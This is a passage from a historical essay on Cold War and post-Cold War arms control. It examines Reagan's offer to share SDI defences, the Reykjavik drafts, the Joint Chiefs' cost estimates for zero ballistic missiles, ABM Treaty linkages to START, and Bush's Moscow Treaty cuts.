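Most of these are reasonable individually, but together they rule out a great deal. The possibilities ranged from sharing research results to sharing the defence technology itself, and it is hard to see how anything close to sharing the technology could have met them all. A country that received a working radar or interceptor could also study how to defeat it. American technology-transfer policy was another obstacle, because in the 1980s the United States and its allies restricted sales of even many ordinary computers to the Soviet Union.

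Sharing research results would have been safer, but it would have done little to show that the United States did not seek superiority, because the Soviet Union would still have had no defence. Poindexter did not say which criterion should take priority when two conflicted. He did promise to look at other methods, including other forms of shared control, so the memorandum rejected Keyworth's scheme but not sharing itself.

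Reagan promised to share the benefits of a defence before his government had worked out how to do it, and officials were still looking for a way months after Reykjavik. In early 1987, Carlucci told him in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Carlucci)* that a secret study called Thresher Rain was in its second phase. Officials had begun it the previous summer, at Reagan's request, to support the offer in the July letter.

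Some of Reagan's advisers had meanwhile settled on a much narrower meaning of sharing. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* records Weinberger remarking in February 1987 that the idea of sharing "has always scared the pants off some". Shultz said they should stress that they were offering "the benefits of SDI, not the technology", and that the whole world would share those benefits through the elimination of ballistic missiles. On this reading, the Soviet Union would benefit from both countries scrapping their missiles, but it would get no American radars or interceptors and would have no say in how the United States used them.

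At the same meeting, Reagan still suggested something larger, an international SDI that would shoot down any ballistic missile, whoever fired it. An international group would monitor the work. Nitze warned that the Soviets would try to pack the group with people they could influence. When Weinberger asked whether the United States would wait for Soviet agreement before going ahead, Reagan answered, "Hell no!"

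### The two texts at Reykjavik

On the afternoon of 12 October 1986, Gorbachev read out a counterproposal to an American draft, and after an hour's break Reagan returned with a final text. Both texts appear in the American notes of the session, which the Margaret Thatcher Foundation has put online. The drafts shared a timetable and some wording.

| | Final US text | Soviet text |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
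| Tests of defences | Whatever the treaty permits | No tests of space components in space; laboratory work only |
| By the end of 1991 | Cut strategic offensive arms by 50 percent | Cut strategic offensive arms by 50 percent |
| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles | Eliminate all strategic offensive arms, bombers included |
| After ten years | Either side may deploy defences unless both agree otherwise | The two sides negotiate what to do next |

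Under the American text, the missiles would go first and the defences would follow, with a date replacing the vague trigger of June. In his directive, Reagan reasoned that once the missiles had gone, a defence would only have to deal with a few that the Soviets had hidden or that other countries had built. The Soviets could not easily test hidden missiles as complete weapons, so they would lose confidence in them over time. Under those conditions, he wrote, there would be "little question" that a scaled-down defence was feasible, even with the progress made so far. In 1983 he had hoped instead that a defence would make disarmament possible.

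The American text also contains nothing about sharing. Reagan made that offer orally, telling Gorbachev that the United States would make the defence available to the Soviets if they wanted it. In February he recalled having put an advance agreement to share "on the table". If Gorbachev had signed the American text, he would have had no written right to any American technology. He did not take the offer seriously, saying that the United States would not even share "milking machines". Savranskaya and Blanton suggest that he could have accepted it and left Washington under pressure to deliver. That would have been awkward, because Washington's experts had just rejected the most ambitious plan for sharing the defence.

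A less noticeable change removed a condition from the limits on defences. In the first American draft that afternoon, the limits would last only "as long as these reductions continue at the appropriate pace", so either side could abandon them if the other stopped making cuts. The final text replaced this with an unconditional promise, taken from the Soviet draft, not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years. Reagan maintained in his directive that the United States had kept its right to leave the treaty if the Soviets seriously breached it or if supreme national interests required it. The text contains no such exception, so the two governments might well have disagreed about when the promise stopped binding them.

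They never got that far because they disagreed over the laboratory clause. Gorbachev asked whether the Americans had left out the reference to laboratories on purpose, and Reagan confirmed that they had. Gorbachev offered to write in "experimental" work, including mock-ups and prototypes, as long as it stayed indoors. Reagan replied that researchers eventually have to test what they have made outdoors. He asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favour, because conservatives at home were already attacking him and he had promised not to give up SDI. Gorbachev said that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he agreed to start cutting weapons while the Americans tested a large space defence.

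Reagan's best answer was that there would be no missiles left for the defence to shoot down. That would have been true in 1997, but Gorbachev was worried about the years before then. By 1994, for example, the Soviet Union would have scrapped well over half its missiles, and the United States might have spent eight years testing weapons in space. If the agreement then collapsed, the United States could deploy a defence against a much smaller Soviet force. Georgy Arbatov, one of Gorbachev's advisers, told Nitze during the summit that the American plan required "an exceptional level of trust".

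Gorbachev softened his position somewhat after Reykjavik. On 30 October the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's leading committee, discussed allowing tests in the air and at test sites on the ground, though still not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that he had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula. That seems to overstate the shift, because at the summit he had objected most strongly to tests in space. Still, the shift would have given negotiators a basis for talks, but in November Shultz refused to discuss what the treaty permitted. In February Weinberger was still insisting that the United States should not negotiate about it.

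### The price of zero missiles

In November 1986, Reagan ordered the Joint Chiefs of Staff to plan for a world without ballistic missiles, in National Security Decision Directive 250. They gave him their first reactions on 19 December, in a 35-minute discussion. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting*, the chairman, Admiral William Crowe, said that a 50 percent cut in five years would not endanger deterrence, but that eliminating ballistic missiles in ten was "a completely different challenge".

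Each service then described what it would need. General Larry Welch of the Air Force wanted more bombers and cruise missiles to get through Soviet air defences, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Admiral Carlisle Trost pointed out that many Soviet attack submarines spent their time guarding ballistic missile submarines, and would be free for other work if those missiles were scrapped. General John Wickham said the Army would have to speed up its modernisation programme, at a cost of $180 billion, and was also short of 200,000 posts. General Paul Kelley of the Marines said that the protection America offered its allies had "really depended on ballistic missiles".

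Reagan assured them that he was not "living in a dream world". He said the Soviets could join in arms reduction or lose an arms race. Weinberger thought the country had the resources to rely more on conventional forces but added, "We don't have the votes." The Democrats had just won control of the Senate.

Gregg and Watson, two aides to Vice President George Bush, sent him their own account of the meeting in *Memorandum From the Vice President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Gregg)*. They wrote that the Chiefs never told Reagan directly that they disagreed with him, "but the message was there". They also noticed that neither Reagan nor Weinberger had mentioned SDI. Reagan seems to have understood the message, at least in part. That evening he wrote in *Diary Entry* (1986) that the Chiefs "have concerns" about the policy of striving for zero ballistic missiles.

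The CIA was no more enthusiastic. *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* (Wilson, 2025) describes a long paper that Robert Gates, the agency's acting director, sent to the White House in January 1987. Gates thought the Soviets were very unlikely to accept the plan, but would be better placed to exploit it than most people realised. The agency expected Britain and France to keep opposing the plan and China to come under great pressure to join, although China's deterrent against the Soviet Union consisted entirely of ballistic missiles.

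The Chiefs' full study reached Reagan in April 1987. It found that the country could hold down risk or cost "but not both". According to the summary attached to Carlucci's covering memorandum, avoiding added risk would cost about $390 billion more than Reagan's directive allowed.

| Extra spending | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Nuclear offensive forces | 139 |
| Air defence | 36 |
| Defence against submarines | 37 |
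| Ballistic missile defence | 37 |
| Conventional forces | about 140 |

Less than a tenth of this money was for missile defence. The rest was to fill the role of American missiles, or to guard against the bombers, cruise missiles and conventional forces the Soviets might build instead. The Chiefs expected the Soviet Union to have about 450 bombers and up to 2,000 sea-launched cruise missiles by 1996. Even a perfect interceptor would not have removed these costs, because it would not have stopped bombers or tank divisions. American missiles also made up for weaknesses elsewhere, though Reagan had been treating Soviet missiles as the main obstacle to giving up the American ones.

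The total deserves some suspicion. The Chiefs described the conventional forces as hedges that the country might need, depending on what the Soviets did. Wickham's $180 billion for the Army alone was more than the later estimate for all conventional forces, and it would have paid to finish a programme the Army already wanted. Armed services that dislike a plan have reason to ask for a lot in return for carrying it out. But Reagan had told the Chiefs to keep risk roughly constant while removing weapons that made up nearly two-thirds of American nuclear forces, so even an honest estimate was likely to be high.

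Weinberger also raised a problem with the order of events. The United States would need a missile defence before 1996 as a precaution against Soviet cheating, he wrote, and the Reykjavik terms did not allow an adequate one by then. He preferred to phase in the defence as the missiles were eliminated, much as Reagan had proposed in June. The Chiefs recommended postponing the goal of zero missiles and pursuing the 50 percent cut instead. They wanted a new deadline at least ten years away if the Soviets ever showed interest. The analysis stopped there on Carlucci's advice.

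The offer had been shrinking for some months before that. At the February meeting, Weinberger's department wanted the promise not to deploy advanced defences to last only until 1991, half as long as Reagan had offered in Iceland. Weinberger saw no inconsistency because the Soviets had not accepted the offer, "so we can withdraw it". Shultz wanted to keep a period of non-deployment but separate it from the elimination of missiles. The two secretaries disagreed about almost everything else in arms control, but neither still argued for the plan Reagan had put to Gorbachev four months earlier.

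### What survived

The parts of the bargain that did not depend on a defence did much better. Early in 1987 Gorbachev stopped making an agreement on medium-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI, and in December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Wilson reports that they also settled the basic formula that month for what became the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I). The formula grew out of the first five years of the Reykjavik plan and adopted ceilings discussed there, of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules. Cockell (1987), in *Memorandum From William Cockell of the National Security Council Staff*, described the Chiefs as "reasonably comfortable" with this part of the plan.

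Neither treaty required a transition to defence. The plan to eliminate all ballistic missiles in a second five-year period disappeared from the negotiations, as did Nitze's proposed long-term shift from offensive to defensive weapons.

The idea of sharing defences returned briefly after the Soviet Union collapsed. In January 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin proposed a global defence system that would combine American work on SDI with Russian technology. In June he and President George Bush agreed to explore a Global Protection System against limited missile attacks, with a shared early-warning centre and possible joint work on technology. Officials from both countries met several times that year. The Clinton administration, which took office in January 1993, let the project lapse.

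These talks came closer to real sharing than anything in Reagan's time, mostly because politics had changed. The interagency group of 1986 had worried about teaching an enemy how to defeat the system, but in 1992 Russia was asking to be a partner. Still, Bush and Yeltsin agreed only to explore the idea, and neither promised to give up missiles once the system existed. At the same summit, they agreed on further deep cuts in warheads without waiting for a defence.

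### Did Reagan mean it?

Some evidence suggests that American officials made an offer they expected, or wanted, the Soviets to refuse. In October 1984 Nitze told Dam that he saw little chance of agreement, and that engaging Moscow on "grand principles" was worthwhile mainly for the sake of public opinion and the allies. Weinberger's objection led to the demand for zero missiles in July 1986, yet in December he told Reagan that zero in ten years caused him serious problems. In February he said that the non-deployment pledge in the July letter had entailed "no real cost to the SDI program". A government has little to lose from making such an offer if it gives up nothing by waiting and may deploy its defence if the other side refuses.

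Rodman was trying to calm conservatives who thought Reagan had given away too much, so he had reason to make the concession sound small. Perle, who knew the programme well, thought the concession was large. All these remarks are evidence about Reagan's advisers, who disagreed with one another and often with him.

The evidence about Reagan himself, however, suggests that he was sincere. In a secret meeting with no foreign audience, he asked for a plan to share the defence. He commissioned a study of how to do it and was still pressing the idea on reluctant colleagues the following February. He also ordered the Chiefs to plan for zero missiles when he could have let the subject drop. Wilson, who compiled the State Department's volume of these documents, was sceptical when he first read that Reagan truly wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but says that twenty years of working with the records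 have increasingly convinced him. Savranskaya and Blanton call the offer to share "apparently sincere".

The Reykjavik text is also hard to explain as a trap. American officials went to Iceland expecting to prepare for a later summit, and their briefing papers dealt with modest ceilings on missile warheads. They drew on earlier work for the final offer but wrote it in an afternoon, in response to Soviet demands. If they had only wanted the Soviets to refuse, they would not have needed to accept a ten-year limit that would anger their own supporters.

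It seems most likely that Reagan meant the offer and that much of his government did not expect to have to carry it out. He was sincere both in wanting to eliminate the missiles and in refusing to confine SDI to the laboratory. But he asked what eliminating them would cost only after he had proposed it, and he offered to share a defence before anyone had found an acceptable way to do so.

Like the Reykjavik text, the July letter was *never agreed*. The 1992 talks belong in the same category because they ended before either country had made a promise that could come due. Reagan's promise to share defences also belongs there because it was too vague to judge any other way. His cabinet disagreed about whether it covered hardware or only the absence of missiles.

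If Gorbachev had signed on 12 October, the 50 percent cut would probably have gone ahead, since the Chiefs supported it and the two countries later agreed to a similar cut. The second half is much more doubtful. Neither Shultz nor Weinberger was defending the promise four months after Reagan made it, and Reagan was due to leave office in January 1989, with almost eight years of the plan still to run. To keep the promise, his successors would have had to persuade Congress to pay for the replacement forces or accept a risk that the Chiefs had advised against.

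## Treaty texts: cuts tied to the ABM Treaty, 1972 to 2002

The ABM Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev argued over at Reykjavik, was half of a bargain the two superpowers made in Moscow on 26 May 1972. They gave up all but small defences against long-range missiles and froze the number of their missile launchers for five years. Over the next thirty years, American, Soviet and Russian officials tied limits on missiles to limits on defences in several formal texts. These texts test conditional promises better than Reagan's offers do, because governments signed them or read them into the record, and most of the events they described eventually happened.

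### The 1972 bargain

The idea of limiting missile defences came from Washington, and Moscow disliked it at first. In January 1964 William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, suggested to the Soviet ambassador that both countries give up large ABM systems. The Soviet Union was already building one around Moscow. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, sums up the Soviet view at the time as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral". When the United States proposed strict limits on defences in 1967, Moscow replied that the talks should cover offensive weapons too. By the spring of 1971 their positions had reversed, according to a chronology by NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks. The Soviets wanted to discuss only defences, while the Americans insisted on at least a start on limiting offensive missiles. They settled on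 a permanent treaty for defences and a temporary agreement for offensive missiles, with more talks to follow.

The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building a nationwide defence against long-range missiles or laying the groundwork for one. Each country could have two sites at least 1,300 kilometres apart, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each (State Department, 1972). Neither could develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, or transfer ABM systems to its allies. Each would monitor the other with its own satellites and other equipment, and a joint commission would discuss complaints. In 1974 they cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States chose the silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and deactivated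 that site in 1976.

A hundred interceptors could do little against an opponent with more than a thousand missiles. The treaty's drafters intended this, so that neither side would need extra missiles to get through the other's defences. The State Department described limits on defences as "an important factor in curbing competition in the strategic offensive arms race".

The Interim Agreement on offensive arms temporarily restricted new missile launchers. Neither country could start building new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles, and each could add submarine launchers only by retiring older launchers.

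| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missile launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers allowed without retiring others | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The agreement limited the number of launchers but not the number of warheads, so the United States could keep replacing older missiles with the Minuteman III and the Poseidon, which each carried several warheads. The Soviet Union could likewise replace its older missiles with ones that carried several warheads.

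The missile freeze and the ABM Treaty both took effect on 3 October 1972. The text in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* cites "the relationship between strategic offensive and defensive arms" and provides that the freeze could take effect only when the treaty did. The freeze was to last five years, but the treaty had no expiry date, so the United States had accepted permanent limits on defences in return for temporary limits on Soviet missiles.

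### The American deadline of 1977

On 9 May 1972 Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, tried to correct this imbalance by telling the Soviets that if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive arms within five years, "U.S. supreme interests could be jeopardized". If that happened, he said, "it would constitute a basis for withdrawal from the ABM Treaty". The full text is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972).

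The United States promised to do without missile defences if the Soviet Union agreed to tighter limits on its missiles by the autumn of 1977. Anyone could check whether the two countries had reached a new agreement by then.

The United States and the Soviet Union had not reached a fuller agreement by the U.S. deadline. In November 1977 they reviewed the ABM Treaty and jointly declared that it was operating effectively. They signed a fuller agreement, SALT II, in June 1979, but President Jimmy Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it never entered into force. No treaty in force required both countries to cut their strategic offensive arms until START I took effect in December 1994. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty for almost 25 years after the deadline it had set.

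The United States broke no promise by staying in the treaty, because Smith had claimed a right to leave but had not promised to use it. The threat was also weak by the deadline. The United States had shut down its only ABM site the year before, so leaving would have allowed it to build defences it had just decided it could do without. Smith ended his statement by saying that the administration would report it to Congress, which suggests that he was speaking partly to senators who might worry about giving up defences permanently.

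### A radar and a new reading

In the 1980s each government accused the other of cheating on the treaty or preparing to, and both had a point.

In July 1983 the United States revealed that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 800 kilometres from the nearest border. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors for a nationwide defence. Moscow maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

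At a review of the treaty in August 1988, the Americans demanded that the Soviets dismantle the radar and warned that there could be no START agreement while it existed. The Soviets offered to dismantle its equipment if the two sides agreed to observe the treaty as signed in 1972. In a statement published by the Federation of American Scientists (1988), they complained that Washington had reduced the whole review to demands about a station "which does not yet exist". A year later they dropped their condition and agreed to eliminate the radar. This suggests that their legal case was weak, since a government with a strong one would probably have asked for something in return, though they may simply have wanted START by then.

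The Soviet condition targeted a new American reading of the treaty. In 1972 the two sides had agreed to discuss specific limits on any future ABM systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. In October 1985 the Reagan administration argued that this clause governed the testing of such weapons, rather than the treaty's ban on developing and testing space-based systems. This "broad" reading would allow the United States to develop and test lasers in space as long as it did not deploy them, whereas the "narrow" reading applied that ban to every technology.

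The State Department's letter of 1972 supports the narrow reading. It listed the development and testing of space-based systems as prohibited, with no exception for new technology. But its passage on future systems mentioned only a ban on deployment, so the ambiguity that Reagan's lawyers claimed had some basis. Reagan's administration continued to run SDI by the narrow reading while insisting that it was entitled to use the broad one. President Bill Clinton's administration formally returned to the narrow reading in July 1993.

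By 1988 the United States was still observing the treaty but no longer accepted the reasoning behind it. Instructions for that year's review, published in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, told the American delegation not to accept language suggesting that the treaty was "working effectively", which American officials had agreed to say in 1977. The delegation also had to reject any suggestion that mutual vulnerability was "a workable long-term security solution".

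Neither government left the treaty over these disputes, although a Soviet radar built in a prohibited location would have given the United States a stronger justification than most. The disputes slowed the next round of cuts.

### The Soviet statement on START I

After Reykjavik, the Soviet Union kept demanding a binding pledge that neither side would leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. In 1987 the Americans offered a pledge lasting through 1994, after which each side would be free to deploy defences. At the Washington summit that December, the leaders issued a joint statement that each government could interpret as it liked. The statement, which Nazarkin calls a "lip-stick compromise", left the START talks stuck.

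Nazarkin, who became head of the Soviet delegation in April 1989, thought it awkward to sign one treaty promising not to leave another. By his own account, he suggested to the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in early 1986 that the Soviet Union drop its demand for this pledge and instead announce that it would leave START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. Shevardnadze took notes but did not react. In September 1989, he adopted roughly this position at a meeting in Wyoming with the US secretary of state, James Baker. Nazarkin may overstate his own role, but NTI's chronology confirms that the Soviets dropped the demand at that meeting.

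The formal version followed on 13 June 1991, when the two sides read statements to each other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991) reproduces both. The Soviet statement tied the START cuts to continued limits on missile defence. According to it, START "may be effective and viable only under conditions of compliance with" the ABM Treaty. The "extraordinary events" that allowed a country to leave START would include either side's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which would be easy to identify.

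The Americans replied that this claim was "without legal or military foundation", but conceded that they could not "circumscribe" the Soviet right to leave START if Moscow believed its supreme interests were in danger. Legally, that was all the Soviets needed, because a country wanting to leave would decide for itself whether its interests were in danger. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July with these opposite views on the record.

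### Russia's conditions for START II

Bush and Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. It would have reduced each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed warheads and banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Its preamble, as given in Archivio Disarmo's *START II* (1993), mentioned both countries' obligations under the ABM Treaty but attached no consequence to them.

The US Senate approved START II in 1996. Bleek (2000), in *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved*, describes a much slower process in Moscow. Many members of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, thought Russia had conceded too much. To help the treaty win approval, the two governments agreed in 1997 to extend the deadline for carrying it out by five years. The Duma still postponed its votes, once after American air strikes on Iraq and again after the strikes on Yugoslavia.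 It approved the treaty in April 2000 by 288 votes to 131, after Vladimir Putin had become president and spoken in favor of it.

The Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification* translates the conditions that the Duma attached to START II. Article 2 listed six kinds of event that would entitle Russia to leave the treaty, including American withdrawal from or infringement of the ABM Treaty. Article 4 required the Russian president to reconsider START II if the two countries had not concluded a further treaty by the end of 2003. Like the Soviet statement of 1991, these articles set conditions for leaving a treaty.

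Article 9 worked differently, by keeping the treaty from taking effect. Russia would not exchange the documents needed to bring START II into force until the United States had ratified the 1997 extension and a set of ABM Treaty agreements signed the same day. One of those agreements made Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty. Others distinguished the defences the treaty limited from defences against shorter-range missiles. For example, they allowed interceptors no faster than 3 kilometres per second if nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range of more than 3,500 kilometres.

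Russia was in effect asking the Senate to endorse the ABM Treaty again. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thought the treaty wrongly held back American defences and had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved, unless the Senate approved the successor states as parties. He indicated that the ABM agreements would fail, which was largely why the Clinton administration had not submitted the package by the time Russia ratified. START II therefore could not enter into force, even while the United States was still observing the ABM Treaty.

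Putin threatened much more than the law provided for. According to Bleek, Putin told the Duma that Russia would abandon START II and every other treaty limiting nuclear or conventional arms if the United States destroyed the ABM Treaty.

### The United States leaves

Article XV of the ABM Treaty let either country withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The withdrawing country had to give six months' notice and name the events, but it did not need the agreement of any court or commission.

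President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001. In the diplomatic note, included in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States said that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia were now cooperative. It attributed the withdrawal to threats from outside the treaty. States and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and some states were developing long-range missiles to deliver them. The United States did not cite Russian missiles, which the Americans of 1972 had expected to be the reason for any withdrawal.

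Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, set out the administration's arguments for withdrawal in an article reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002). He argued that North Korea and Iran were working on long-range missiles, and that the treaty prevented the United States from building a defence against them or sharing one with allies. He also thought a treaty that rested on the ability of the United States and Russia to destroy each other no longer suited their relationship, and he expected no arms race between them.

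The Senate also supported a limited defence, and in 1999 had voted 97 to 3 to deploy one as soon as the technology allowed. Clinton had tried to amend the treaty before Bush withdrew from it. In January 2000 Clinton's officials proposed letting each side protect its whole territory from a single site with 100 interceptors, the number the treaty already permitted for a smaller area. Russia refused to amend the treaty.

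Russia argued, in part, that the United States had not shown which of the treaty's provisions blocked its plans. In June 2001 Putin suggested that the two countries identify the provisions that prevented a response to the new threats, but American officials could not yet describe the system they meant to build. When Bush announced the withdrawal, Putin called it "mistaken" in a televised statement, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty, December 13* (2001). He warned against replacing the treaty with a legal vacuum. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, feared that the decision might provoke an arms race, especially in missiles. Democrats in Congress had argued that Russia and China would find ways to overwhelm an American defence, leaving the United States no safer.

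The American case was strongest on how the threat would develop, since North Korea later tested missiles with the range to reach the United States. It was weaker on urgency, because the note described these missiles as under development. Bush also cited the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the attackers used airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped.

In July 2001 a Pentagon review group found that planned tests could violate the treaty, and the secretary of defence, Donald Rumsfeld, said that the country was "certainly not going to breach the Treaty". The United States followed the withdrawal procedure, giving notice and waiting the required six months. In the terms used for the other cases, the American promise to do without a nationwide defence was kept for thirty years and then *withdrawn*.

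### What Russia did in return

The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day the Russian foreign ministry announced that it saw no "prerequisites for the entry of the START II Treaty into force". Russia no longer considered itself bound by a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

START II was never in force, so Russia could not withdraw from it, though newspapers and reference works often describe this as a withdrawal. The ministry gave two reasons, first that the United States had refused to ratify START II and the 1997 agreements, and second that it had withdrawn from the ABM Treaty. The first reason was slightly unfair, since the Senate had approved the original treaty in 1996, but the ministry was right that the condition in Article 9 had never been met, so Russia's promise lapsed. The American withdrawal removed any remaining hope for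 START II, though the treaty had already been stalled for two years.

The main loss was START II's ban on multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one silo. Those two warheads destroy ten if the missile inside carries ten, but only one if it carries one, in which case the attacker uses up its arsenal faster than its victim's. Missiles with many warheads in fixed silos therefore give the other side a reason to strike first and their owner a reason to launch them early. START II would have required the United States to give up its MX missile and Russia its SS-18 and SS-24.

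Land-based missiles were the core of the Russian force, so Russia had the most to gain from escaping the ban. Bellona (2002), a Norwegian environmental group that follows Russian nuclear affairs, reported that the nationalist politician Vladimir Zhirinovsky called the day a "holiday". Bush's officials had repeatedly said that more Russian missiles with multiple warheads would not be a significant threat. That view makes sense if the two countries would never again come close to war, which was the premise of Bush's whole policy.

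The cuts in warhead numbers survived the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. On the day he gave notice, Bush repeated a pledge to reduce to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads, and Putin proposed between 1,500 and 2,200. Both ranges were well below START II's, but the figures are not strictly comparable because Bush's covered only "operationally deployed" warheads.

The event described in the Soviet statement of 1991 had now occurred, but Russia stayed in START I until the treaty expired in December 2009. Putin had told his country in December 2001 that the American decision did "not pose a threat to the national security of the Russian Federation", because Russia had long had the means to get through a missile defence. That made it hard to claim six months later that Russia's supreme interests were in danger. Russia also had little to gain by leaving. Both sides had finished the cuts required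 by START I in late 2001, so Russia would have had to spend money to rebuild what it had scrapped, and it would have lost its right to inspect American forces.

Russia therefore kept its promise under START I for seven years after the condition attached to it had failed. Nazarkin recalls with some regret how much time the two sides lost in the 1980s arguing over a link that Russia did not use when it could have.

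### Conditions on joining and conditions on leaving

The links to the ABM Treaty that worked were conditions for an agreement to take effect. The 1972 freeze could not begin without the ABM Treaty, and START II could not begin until the US Senate approved the 1997 agreements. Russia did not have to decide anything in 2002 for the second condition to work, because START II would stay out of force unless the United States acted. In the late 1980s, the Soviet demand for a pledge not to leave the ABM Treaty similarly held up START for about three years.

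Smith's statement of 1972 and the Soviet statement of 1991 had less practical effect than Article XV of the ABM Treaty, which gave the United States a lawful way out and Russia six months to prepare. Each statement gave in advance a reason for leaving a treaty, but both treaties already let a country leave for any reason it judged serious enough. When the event occurred, the government concerned had to weigh what it would lose by leaving, and both governments stayed. The statements may still have reassured legislators and generals at home who might otherwise have opposed the treaties.

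The legal form of these conditions may matter less than it seems. The Duma wrote strict conditions into START II partly because many of its members disliked the treaty, and by 2002 Russia had good reasons to keep START I whatever its diplomats had said in 1991. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was fully public, yet Russia gave up only START II, which would have eliminated its largest missiles, and kept START I, whose cuts it had already made.

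## Treaties and offers after the ABM Treaty, 2001 to 2026

George W. Bush seems to have done what Reagan only proposed. In 2004 the United States installed the first interceptors of a national missile defence in silos in Alaska. It also cut its deployed strategic warheads from nearly 6,000 at the end of 2001 to about 2,200 by early 2009, though the two figures are based on different counting rules. If the cuts depended on the defence, Bush kept a disarmament promise conditioned on future defensive technology, and the obstacles that theorists describe look less serious.

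### Whether Bush's cuts depended on his defences

In *Remarks at the National Defense University*, delivered on 1 May 2001, Bush (2001) called for a "new framework" that would allow missile defences and "encourage still further cuts in nuclear weapons". Seven months later, he gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. In the speech, he did not say how many warheads would be cut or set a test that a defence had to pass. He said the United States would deploy defences "when ready" and "move quickly" to reduce its nuclear forces. Daalder and Lindsay (2001), in *Missile Defense Plan Short on Substance*, complained the next day that he had left open both the kind of defence and the depth of the cuts. Bush also hoped that the United States and Russia might one day cooperate in a joint defence, which was much less than Reagan had offered.

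Bush first announced the range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads in November 2001, and he and Putin wrote it into the Moscow Treaty, which they signed on 24 May 2002. Each country had to reduce its warheads to that range by 31 December 2012 and could choose its own mix of weapons. The treaty set up no inspections, and none of its articles made the cuts depend on missile defence.

Some evidence does connect the two policies. In July 2001 Bush and Putin agreed to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together. The Pentagon's nuclear policy review, sent to Congress around the end of that year, argued that defences and better non-nuclear weapons would reduce the risk of going down to the new range. Bush's officials evidently saw defences as one reason to be comfortable with lower numbers.

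The timing counts against any stronger claim. Bush signed the Moscow Treaty three weeks before the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect and two years before the first interceptor was in its silo. When the United States got down to 2,200 warheads, it had roughly two dozen interceptors. Bush had said the interceptors were for "a small number of missiles" in the hands of hostile governments. Most of the warheads he was removing existed because of the Soviet Union, and a defence against a few North Korean missiles could not replace them. In his speech, Bush justified the cuts by saying that "the cold war is over".

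Other presidents had also made or planned deep cuts without waiting for a defence. In 1997 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to aim for 2,000 to 2,500 warheads in a third START treaty, and they reaffirmed the ABM Treaty at the same meeting. That range is close to the younger Bush's, because his count left out the warheads of submarines under repair. *From the Archives* (2026), a collection from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), reprints a speech in which the elder President Bush announced sweeping reductions after the Cold War. The editors now think those cuts were naive, and they may be right, but he did not make them depend on interceptors. As a candidate, the younger Bush argued in *New leadership on national security* (Bush 2000) that the country could go well below START II because it should not keep weapons its planners did not need. President Barack Obama later negotiated a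 lower limit of 1,550 while his administration was halting the interceptor force at 30, short of the 44 that Bush had planned.

The cuts would therefore very probably have come even without missile defence. Missile defence may have made it easier for Bush to get them through, since a Republican president who had just left the ABM Treaty was hard to attack as weak, and the Senate approved the Moscow Treaty by 95 votes to none.

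Bush kept his promise to reduce deployed warheads almost four years early, but that promise was tied to a date, not to the development of a defence. It also required little sacrifice, because the treaty allowed both countries to store the warheads they removed. Bush did, however, separately order a cut of nearly half in the total American stockpile in 2004, which the government completed in 2007.

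### Obama's statement in Prague

Obama reversed the link between defence and disarmament, suggesting that the United States might stop building a defence if the weapons it was meant to counter no longer existed.

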